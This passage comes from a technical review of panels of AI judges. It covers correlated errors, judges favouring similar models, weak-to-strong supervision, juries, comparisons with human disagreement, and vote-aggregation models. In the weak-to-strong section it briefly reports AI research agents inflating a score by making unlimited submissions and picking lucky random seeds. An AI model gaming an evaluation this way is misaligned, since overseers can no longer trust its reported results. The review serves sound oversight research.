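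| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accepted, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accepted, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The definition of phi explains this. The chance that both models accept a false claim is the product of their error rates plus a term for the correlation, and each part accounted for about half of the total. If the new model has a higher error rate, the increase in the product can easily offset a modest fall in the correlation term. Two of the five families contributed only one model each, and both models were less accurate. With those two families excluded, mixing families lowered the share of jointly accepted false claims by about one percentage point with the first probe type and not at all with the second.

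Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator would learn far more by running two candidate judges on labelled items than by checking which companies made them. On average, the second probe disagreed with only about two-fifths of the better probe's errors, so comparing the two would have missed the rest.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated most of the Decider's confident errors, even though the Decider is a different kind of judge. All models can fail on the same item, whatever their size or origin. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them. At least one model was right on 94.8% of the problems, compared with 83.6% for the best single model, but closing that gap requires knowing which model to believe on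 each problem. On an easier mixture of questions with 15 models, choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. None of Chen's four automatic selectors clearly gained anything, and one of them, a language model that read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best single model every time.

Answer format also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen asked the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, there were ten that every model got wrong. Options let a weak model guess correctly, and a lucky guess is most likely when a judge can only choose pass or fail. A correct verdict from one judge on a large panel is therefore weak evidence that any of the judges understood the case.

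### Judges that favour models like themselves

Shared errors also distort the marks a judge gives other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the rest. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the model it marks is right on 60. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 48 questions and they would give the same wrong answer on about three more, so the model would get 51 marks. If both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of those, then both are right on 55 and the model gets 64 marks, four more than its true score. In the real data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger models by marking their right answers wrong.

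Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism in a more realistic setting. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges generally gave higher marks to models whose errors were similar to their own, including models from other families. After controlling for the marked model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones. The experiment cannot show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

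Using judges of different origins can therefore help when a panel compares several systems, even if no individual verdict becomes more accurate. If each judge favours a different system, averaging their verdicts should cancel some of the favouritism.

### What a weaker teacher knows

The best-studied case in which a weaker model's knowledge might help a stronger one comes from training. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first released in 2023, used it as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

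$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. With the smallest teacher, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, which is the task closest to judging.

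Burns and colleagues proposed that the weak labels bring out what the strong model already knows. Goel and colleagues asked whether the teacher also contributes knowledge. They trained three students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so that difference accounted for much of the raw relationship.

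One student was trained on correct labels and another on the teacher's labels. On items that the teacher got right and the first student got wrong, the second student was right 42% of the time. Goel and colleagues say only knowledge from the teacher can explain this. But two training runs of the same model also differ by chance, which could account for part of the result.

Their averages also roughly show whether a small model errs on different items from a large one. The small teachers were right on 79.2% of items, the large students trained on correct labels on 86.3%, and at least one of the two on 89.2%. Their errors therefore only partly overlapped: out of 1,000 items, only the small model was right on about 29, and only the large one on about 100. When they disagreed, the large model was wrong 22% of the time, compared with 14% overall. The small model's disagreement was a weak sign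 that the large one was wrong, but siding with the small model would have been a mistake more than three times out of four.

Since then, progress has been fast on small models and doubtful on large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. That figure may be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring and some picked lucky random seeds. Of the two methods the researchers tried on other tasks, one worked for both mathematics and code, and the other only for mathematics.

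Several of the agents' methods use disagreement directly. One, which scored 0.93, gives a training example very little weight if the teacher's label conflicts with a signal from inside the student, since at least one of them must be wrong. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each item. When Wen and colleagues tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they read the large model's own preferences too crudely.

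### Juries of small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the usual citation in favour of varied panels. Its jury was three inexpensive models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The jury cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 and agreed better with human graders. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether a model's reply matched it. The table shows agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

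| Questions | GPT-4 | Average jury member | Best jury member | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

Most of the jury's lead over GPT-4 comes from GPT-4's poor performance on this task. Haiku alone beats GPT-4 on all three sets. The jury scores 0.02 to 0.03 above its average member and about level with its best, with differences from +0.014 to −0.006. Kohli's panel shows a similar pattern on MNLI. The two papers seem to contradict each other because Verga and colleagues compared their jury with GPT-4, which wasn't a member, while Kohli compared nine judges with the best of the nine and found that they did no better together.

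With a jury, the operator doesn't have to guess which member to trust. Command R was the best judge on TriviaQA and the worst on HotpotQA, but the jury was never far behind the best judge.

GPT-4's failure is also the clearest example here of a more capable model making different mistakes. The task required little more than matching a reply to a reference, but Verga and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used its background knowledge instead. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, while the same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge. A smaller judge may therefore correct a larger one on tasks where background knowledge causes errors, although here a better prompt removed most of the difference.

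### When a weaker judge's vote should count

When only two verdicts are possible, the more accurate of two judges is right in most of their disagreements, because the difference between their accuracies equals the share of items on which only the more accurate judge is right minus the share on which only the other is right. A single weaker judge should therefore overrule a stronger one only on a recognisable type of item where the weaker judge has the better record.

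Two weaker judges who agree with each other are a different matter. Suppose the best judge is right with probability $a$, each of the others with probability $b$, and all errors are independent. A majority of the three beats the best judge alone only if

$$\left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If the best judge is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the others must be right more than 75% of the time for adding them to improve accuracy. Adding them lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.8% if they are right 70% of the time, and raises it to 92.8% if they are right 80% of the time.

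Shared errors can reverse that gain. Out of 1,000 items, two independent judges with 80% accuracy would together correct the best judge on 64 and wrongly overrule it on 36. If the two instead tend to fail on the same items as each other and the best judge, they might correct it on only 20 and wrongly overrule it on 60. Each of the two is still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy is 86%, below the best judge's 90%.

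Chen tested this with models that answered questions rather than judged. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models, a majority vote was less accurate than the trio's best member, by an average of 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easier mixture. When Chen restricted the choice to models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics, the gain was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

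A weaker judge can also flag possible errors without voting. The table compares two invented judges in this role, each used alongside a best judge that makes 100 errors on 1,000 items.

| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 70% |
| Errors shared with the best judge | 70 | 50 |
| Error correlation with the best judge | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Disagreements with the best judge | 80 | 300 |
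| Best judge wrong among those | 30 (38%) | 50 (17%) |

A person with time to check only 80 items would find 30 errors by following the strong candidate and about 13 by following the weak one, even though the weak candidate looks much more independent and exposes more errors in total. With time to check 300, they would find 50 errors by checking the weak candidate's alarms, only slightly more than the 47 or so they would find by checking the strong candidate's 80 alarms and 220 other items chosen at random.

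Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, make this choice from data. Their method builds a panel one model at a time, using labelled items to estimate how much information each candidate's answers would add about the right label. It outperformed the alternatives they tried on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. If both verdicts are equally common and the errors fall evenly between them, the strong candidate in the table adds about 0.035 bits per item to what the best judge already provides and the weak one adds 0.014, so the strong candidate is the better addition even though it is more correlated with the best judge.

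## Whether the disagreement resembles that of people

A researcher who wants a panel to stand in for human raters has to compare its votes with those of a group of people on the same items.

### Amount, items and individuals

Suppose five shop workers rule on 100 requests to return goods. They are unanimous on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. Five AI judges then rule on the same requests. Three increasingly strict tests can check whether the judges' disagreements resemble the workers'.

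In the *amount* test, researchers check whether the judges disagree as much as the workers do. If a share $p$ of a group votes to accept a request, the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.24 for a three-to-two split and 0 for a unanimous vote, so the workers average 0.096. For marks on a continuous scale, researchers can use the variance or the *differential entropy*, $-\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$, where $f$ is the density of the marks. Entropy is high when marks spread over much of the scale but, unlike variance, stays fairly low when they cluster at the two ends.

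The *items* test checks whether the judges disagree about the same requests as the workers. Judges who split three to two on 40 of the requests that the workers found easy would disagree exactly as much as the workers, but on different requests. The usual measure is the correlation, across requests, between the variance of the workers' votes and the variance of the judges' votes, which would be −0.67 for these judges. The measure ignores direction, because a request that four workers in five accept has the same variance as one that four in five refuse.

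The *individuals* test asks whether the judges differ from each other consistently, and in the ways people do. Perhaps the same two workers side with the customer in all 40 split votes. A panel could split on the same 40 requests with different dissenters each time, and it would contain no lenient judges. As in the factor analysis of mental tests, person $i$'s mark on item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,t_{ik} + e_{ij},$$

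where $m_j$ is the item's average mark, $t_{ik}$ is the strength of trait $k$ in person $i$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that trait on the item, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. To pass, the judges must have traits that persist on new items, and the weights must be similar to those found in people.

### Too little disagreement

Repeated runs of one model usually don't match even the amount of disagreement among people. "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor cook, while "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had 108 people rate the ability implied by such sentences from 1 to 5. They also ran Llama 3.3 70B 20 times on each sentence with each of four layouts of the scale. People rated the "only" sentences 4.31 on average, while the model rated them 5 in all 2,400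 runs. The model's answers hardly changed when Brousse and Radpour varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on some of the items.

Temperature has so little effect because it only rescales the probabilities the model already assigns. At temperature $T$, an answer with probability $p$ at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If a model gives the answer 5 a probability of 99.99% and the answer 4 the remaining 0.01%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of 4 to only about 1%.

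Brousse and Radpour point out that runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgment, while people differ partly because they interpret the sentence differently. More randomness would not fix this, because repeated runs can supply the noise in the equation above but not the traits.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) applied the amount test to 210 everyday inferences, such as inferring from a highway accident that traffic was worse than usual. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each inference from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times. Gemini 3's ratings had lower entropy than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings almost never had higher entropy than people's. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most.

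Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies on 30 of the items. When they raised the temperature, models often began producing endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Asking the models to adopt personas had little effect. Changing the reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change any model's median rating on any item, so a panel that mixed the two settings would still cluster around the same values. Pooling all eight models' ratings brought the distribution closer to the human one, but a second group of people matched the first much better than the pooled models did.

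The shortfall varies greatly between models. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 258 experiments on human commonsense reasoning, covering topics such as blame, other people's beliefs and the behaviour of physical objects. At temperature 1, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 came closest to people, with 72% of the variability found among them. The figure was 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2's variation has the same causes as variation among people.

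Wu and colleagues matched the distribution of people's answers much more closely by asking a model to predict it than by running the model repeatedly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 with stated predictions and 0.29 with repeated runs, where 0 is a perfect match. Someone who only wants to know how much people will disagree may therefore do better to ask one model for a forecast than to count a panel's votes.

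### Mixing models and adding people's details

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tried to increase variety by using different models and giving each simulated person its own profile. They used recordings of 106 people who had each listed as many words beginning with F as they could in a minute. For each person, they gave a model that person's age, education and number of correct words, and asked it to produce a list as that person. They tested 34 models in 45 configurations.

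The people produced 476 different words between them. The most varied model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 in lists of about the same total length. Qiu and colleagues also drew each simulated person's list from a randomly chosen model, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. These mixtures averaged 179 different words and never exceeded 214, so mixing models produced less variety than using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

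The models did not complement each other because they used largely the same words. In an average pair of models, 74% of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. People's lists contained many rare words that only one person produced, while combining models mostly repeated the common ones.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on variety. Turning it on reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total from 226 words to 137, while raising GPT-5.2's effort from low to high increased its total from 139 to 158. Listing words is also a very different task from judging. A panel of models choosing between two replies can disagree without a large vocabulary, but only if the models don't all have the same first preference.

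### Disagreement about the same items

The results are more encouraging on which items judges disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) applied the items test to classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen models, the three researchers and 165 online workers labelled texts using the same written instructions. The models disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified one vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models.

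With only three trained coders, the vote on each text is either unanimous or split two to one, which is a coarse measure of human disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues favour the explanation that models and people disagree about the same texts because the text or the rule is ambiguous. If so, a split vote may mark an item that has no single right answer rather than one that the best judge got wrong.

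*CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two AI judges marking answers to riddles from different cultures. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two human raters also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed (about 3%). Disagreement between the judges was therefore a good sign that an answer was contested, although the human raters still agreed on nearly three-quarters of the answers the judges disagreed on.

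Yet the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal those. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers people had accepted as valid alternatives, compared with about 5% of the answers people had labelled simply correct.

### Reasoning models and contested items

The largest experiment on forecasting human disagreement suggests that the way developers train reasoning models can make the forecasts worse. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 settings, which combined five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining a forecast. A model either stated what share of people would choose a label, or answered repeatedly, with the split among its answers used as the forecast. They tested each setting on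 five datasets, of which one covered hate speech, three covered emotions in online posts, and one covered which of two chatbot replies was more helpful.

Stating the share was better than repeated answers in 95% of comparisons on the items test. Repeated answers were better at predicting the majority's label, which is a different task.

Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 models built on the same base models. The R1 models were trained to reason with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. On items where a third to half of people chose the minority label, the R1 models predicted the split better than their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason longer did not significantly help.

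Step-by-step reasoning did help the chat models, improving their forecasts on these contested items in 70% of comparisons, so the problem seems to lie in the training rather than in reasoning itself. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model and the chat model gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the written guideline as if everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model took account of people's different backgrounds. Mathematics and programming problems have one checkable answer, so training on them may encourage this approach. In the kettle case, a model trained this way might use the exception for faulty goods to predict that everyone will accept the return, even if many readers would stop at the rule about sale goods.

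For contested items, Ni and colleagues measured the gap between the forecast share and the real one. These items split so evenly that a constant forecast of 50% is never off by more than 17 percentage points, while the language models' average gaps ranged from 19 to 29 points across sizes. The measure therefore largely rewards predicting an even split, whether or not the model can tell which items are contested.

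The items test requires telling items apart, and every method did this badly on chatbot replies. The best correlation between forecast and actual variance was 0.23 when models stated the share. Two small models that Ni and colleagues had trained on thousands of human labels scored close to zero on these replies, although one reached 0.55 on hate speech. Some of the weakness may come from the human data, since items could have as few as four labels and another four people might have split differently. Still, comparing chatbot replies is one of the most common jobs for AI judges, and it is the task where these forecasts were least informative about where people disagree.

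### Readers with settled tastes

Some human disagreement comes from people consistently applying different standards. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. They agreed barely more than chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reasoning model received 55.2% of their overall votes.

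An ensemble of AI judges preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. For each quality, the researchers had chosen the judge whose marks best matched people's average marks for 97 older stories. All five judge configurations preferred the reasoning model, in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that were not ties.

The scoring method exaggerates the contrast. The judges marked each story separately from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average won the pair, so a small but steady preference produced near-unanimous results. In the pairs by DeepSeek's two models, an average advantage of 0.2 marks was enough for the reasoning model to win 19 out of 20. But the students gave the reasoning model only 42.9% of their votes on those pairs, so the judges got the direction of the preference wrong as well as its strength.

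The students also differed in stable ways. One chose the reasoning model in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. Some students' overall choices followed engagement and authenticity most closely, while others gave weight to many qualities. The individuals test is meant to detect such differences, although seven students are too few to establish types. A student who first picked a favourite and then rated it higher on every quality would also look consistent.

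### Copies of particular people

A *digital twin* is a model that is given a real person's earlier answers and predicts that person's answers to new questions. Twins are the most direct way to give judges human traits, but accuracy is a misleading measure of their success. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which covers 19 preregistered studies, defines accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and every twin answers 4. Accuracy is 93%, but the twins' answers don't vary, so they give no information about who differs from whom. The paper therefore also measures the correlation between people and their twins on each question, and the ratio of the twins' variation to the people's.

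Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that LLM-based digital twins were 68% to 72% accurate across 17 tasks, but most correlations on individual items were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the correlations were no higher than chance could explain.

Zhang and Ma then applied the individuals test to personality questionnaires. People's answers tend to group into five broad traits, the Big Five. Twins based on Gemma 4 reproduced the five groups whatever information they received, while twins based on other models did so less reliably. But the questions did not have the same weights for twins as for people in any comparison. The weights differed significantly for more than half the questions, and they were often stronger in the twins, so the twins' answers were tied more closely to each trait than people's are.

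Reproducing the groups is limited evidence that the disagreement resembles that of people. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), simulated respondents reproduced the human factor structure in all but one of the studies. But the paper warns that it treated random variation in a model's output as differences between people, and that the data for individual respondents were unsuitable for use. Questions with similar meanings may get similar answers even when the simulated respondent has no stable traits. A convincing test would therefore check whether a judge that is lenient on one set of items is also lenient on another.

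Different models do have lasting differences of this kind, but these may be simpler than people's. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires and found that they varied mainly along one dimension. The models on a panel could therefore each be consistent and still not differ from one another in most of the ways people do.

### Designed examiners

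An operator can also write the differences into the judges' instructions. In the United States, the outcome of a patent application depends partly on which examiner receives it, and nobody sees what another examiner would have decided. In *The Patent Lottery*, Jang, Zidny and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI examiners decide 100 cases that had gone to appeal. The examiners used the same model and procedure but had different numerical settings for strictness, breadth of interpretation, readiness to combine earlier inventions, seniority and specialisation.

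Most of the differences among the panel's examiners came from strictness, one of the five settings designed to make them differ. With neutral settings, the examiners granted the application or asked for amendments in 41.6% of decisions. Raising strictness alone reduced this to 8.0%, while changing any other single setting moved it by less than seven percentage points.

In 99 of the 100 cases, at least one AI examiner reached the same outcome as the appeal board. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence by itself. It is weak because almost every case had votes on both sides. The most lenient type of examiner was favourable in 99.5% of its decisions, and the two strictest types rejected more than 90%. The examiners' overall votes also differed little with the board's decision. On average, 61% of examiners rejected an application when the board had upheld its rejection, and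 57% did when the board had overturned it.

Jang and colleagues chose the settings, so the cause of the disagreement is easy to trace. It is unknown whether the disagreement resembles that of real examiners, because each real application had only one examiner. The experiment also shows a risk for panels of judges, because an instruction to be strict can determine the verdict almost regardless of the case.

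### Why a realistic panel may not be a useful one

AI judges that perfectly reproduced human disagreement would also reproduce the errors people share. Suppose 70% of people make the same mistake on one kind of item, and each of nine judges gives the answer of a randomly chosen person. The majority of the judges would be right only about 10% of the time.

A panel's disagreements can also be useful because they differ from people's. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues collected, people saw an object draped in cloth and chose which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Wu and colleagues picked this example because the models did badly on it, but it illustrates a blind spot that people don't share. If an operator added a judge that recognised the bicycle,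 the panel would split on an item that hardly divides people. That split would fail the items test, but it would alert the operator to the blind spot.

The two aims coincide when people err in different directions, as some did in the casino guesses. But an operator who only wants the right verdict can look for AI judges that err in different directions, without asking whether any person has the same biases.

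### Predicting what people will miss

Like researchers who test oversight schemes, developers who plan to train a model on human ratings may need realistic judges, because they want to know in advance which flaws the raters will overlook.

How much people disagree is a poor guide to which items will mislead a model trained on their ratings. An item that 95% of people get wrong has a variance of only 0.05, compared with 0.16 for one on which they split 80 to 20. A panel that perfectly predicted where people disagree would rank the first item among the safest, although it is the one most likely to mislead the model. To catch such items, the panel also has to predict the majority's mistakes.

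Current models are often too accurate to disagree in the way people do. Zhang and Ma tested whether their twins reproduced 16 effects from research on human judgment, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11. One effect was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. When asked how many African countries there are, three of the models correctly answered 54 in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, whatever number they had seen first. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins refused it at most 9.4% of the time for the models with reported figures.

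*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models simulating exam candidates can partly rank questions from easy to hard, but misestimate how hard the questions are for people and make the differences look too small. The estimates are least reliable for easy questions, which nearly every simulated candidate answers correctly. Similarly, if every judge notices a flaw, the panel can't show whether 2% or 30% of human raters would miss it.

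Correcting the predictions therefore requires some human answers. Zhang and Ma used a sample of people's answers to adjust their personality twins for each question's typical error. This brought the average trait scores close to the human ones but did little to help predict which person would give which answer. Accurate averages may be enough for predicting what a group of raters will miss, because the developer needs to know how often people fail on an item, not which people fail.

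## Using the disagreements, and testing a varied panel

An operator can combine a panel's votes into one verdict, use them to choose items for a closer check, or train a model on them. Errors that the judges share do the most damage in training, because training pushes the model towards them.

### Weighting the votes

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight judges without gold labels. It assumes that each judge $j$ votes "flawed" on a fixed share $f_j$ of flawed items and "sound" on a fixed share $s_j$ of sound ones. The method starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority's. It estimates each judge's two rates from that guess, uses the rates to work out how probable each label is, and repeats until the estimates settle. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give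 the resulting rule:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{sound}\mid \text{votes})} = b + \sum_j w_j J_j, \qquad w_j = \log\frac{f_j}{1-s_j} + \log\frac{s_j}{1-f_j},$$

where $J_j$ is 1 if judge $j$ votes "flawed" and 0 otherwise, and $b$ depends on how common flawed items are and on the judges' rates.

Knowing both rates helps most when judges are lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For a judge at exactly those limits, a rejection multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by 0.25/0.04 = 6.25. An approval divides those odds by only 0.96/0.75 = 1.28, so it takes about seven approvals to offset one rejection.

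A majority vote ignores this asymmetry. Jain and colleagues instead marked feedback invalid whenever at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, which reduced the maximum error in their estimate of a system's share of valid feedback from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8. They needed labelled items to find the threshold of four, and the rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback.

The Dawid–Skene rule also assumes that judges err independently given the correct label. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time and all agree, their votes raise even odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or 98.5% confidence. If the three are copies of one judge, the correct confidence is still 80%.

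Learning the weights from the votes can make this worse. On a panel with three copies of one judge and one better judge, the method fits the votes perfectly by treating the copies' verdict as the truth, which makes the better judge look unreliable. One model run at three similar budgets is close to three copies. The method also helped little with Kohli's nine judges.

### Modelling the dependence

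Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption and add a term for each pair of judges. They borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. If the right label is $y$, the probability of a set of votes is

$$P(J\mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr).$$

Here $h_j$ measures how readily judge $j$ votes "flawed", and $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote "flawed" together. Comparing the probabilities for the two labels gives the voting rule:

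$$\log\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid J)}{P(\text{sound}\mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_j a_jJ_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}J_jJ_k,$$

where $a_j$ and $b_{jk}$ are the differences in $h_j$ and $W_{jk}$ between flawed and sound items. If judges depend on each other in the same way for both labels, the pair terms cancel. What remains is a weighted vote whose weights allow for redundant judges. If the dependence differs between labels, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence.

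Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that ignores this evidence can keep failing no matter how many judges are added. An invented example that meets the conditions of their theorem shows why. On a sound item, 30% of the judges on a very large panel vote "flawed". On three-quarters of flawed items, 90% vote "flawed", but on the other quarter the flaw falls in a blind spot the judges share, and only 10% do. Each judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds of item.

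When only 10% of judges vote that an item is flawed, a rule that assumes the judges are independent treats the vote as overwhelming evidence that the item is sound. It is therefore wrong on a quarter of the flawed items, even with a million judges. The best rule gets almost all of the flawed items right, because 30% of judges vote against sound items, so a vote of only 10% suggests a flaw. This works only if sound items reliably draw more votes against them than items in the blind spot do. If both drew 10%, no rule could tell them apart from the votes.

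Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the rules with six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. The methods learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items without gold labels.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same dependence for both labels | Ising, dependence differs by label |
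|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

In a conference poster, Balasubramanian and colleagues used a larger panel and reported gains of 6 to 10 points over the vote that assumes the judges are independent, although the simpler Ising model did slightly better on summaries. These results compare ways of combining votes, so they don't show whether any of them beats the best single judge.

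Without gold labels, a panel needs at least five judges for its votes to determine all the unknowns in the full Ising model. Three judges produce only eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. That matches Dawid–Skene's seven unknowns, but the full Ising model has 13 for a panel of three.

### When the operator knows each judge's limits

The operator of a varied panel knows how much each judge could reason and what it read. None of the models above uses this information, but it is easy to add.

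One use is to reduce the number of unknowns. Six judges form 15 pairs, each with its own $W_{jk}$ to estimate. The operator could instead assume that $W_{jk}$ depends only on whether two judges share a model, an extract or a similar budget. That leaves four numbers (a baseline and three adjustments), which take far fewer items to estimate.

The operator can also let a judge's rates depend on what it read. A vote $v$ from a judge with context $x$ then adds

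$$\log\frac{P(v\mid \text{return allowed},\,x)}{P(v\mid \text{return not allowed},\,x)}$$

to the log odds. In the earlier example of a returns policy split between three judges, only one saw the exception for faulty goods, and the majority was right just 17% of the time. Suppose the judges without that page vote to refuse 90% of the time whether or not the exception applies. Their votes then add log(0.9/0.9) = 0, and the panel follows the judge with the page, which is right 90% of the time. The catch is that the operator has to recognise which page matters for a given request, perhaps from the passage the dissenting judge quotes.

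How much weight to give a judge's verdict at a given reasoning budget depends on the task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with reasoning on and off. On 16.6% of a test's reasoning problems, only the judge with reasoning was right, and on 1.7% only the judge without it was, so the judge with reasoning was right in 91% of these disagreements. On ordinary chat, the shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, and the judge with reasoning was right in only 59% of disagreements. Using a single weight for both tasks would give the verdict reached with reasoning too much weight on chat or too little on reasoning problems.

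### Referring items to a closer check

The simplest referral rule sends every split vote to a person or a stronger check. *LLMs as a Jury* recommends a version in which a split vote triggers more computation.

The chat results show what such a rule might achieve with two budgets. The judge with reasoning was wrong on 3.9% of items, and the judge without reasoning disagreed with it on 4.5%. Someone who checked only those disagreements would have found 46% of the reasoning judge's errors and missed the rest, on which both judges agreed. That is encouraging, but a second run with reasoning might have found as many.

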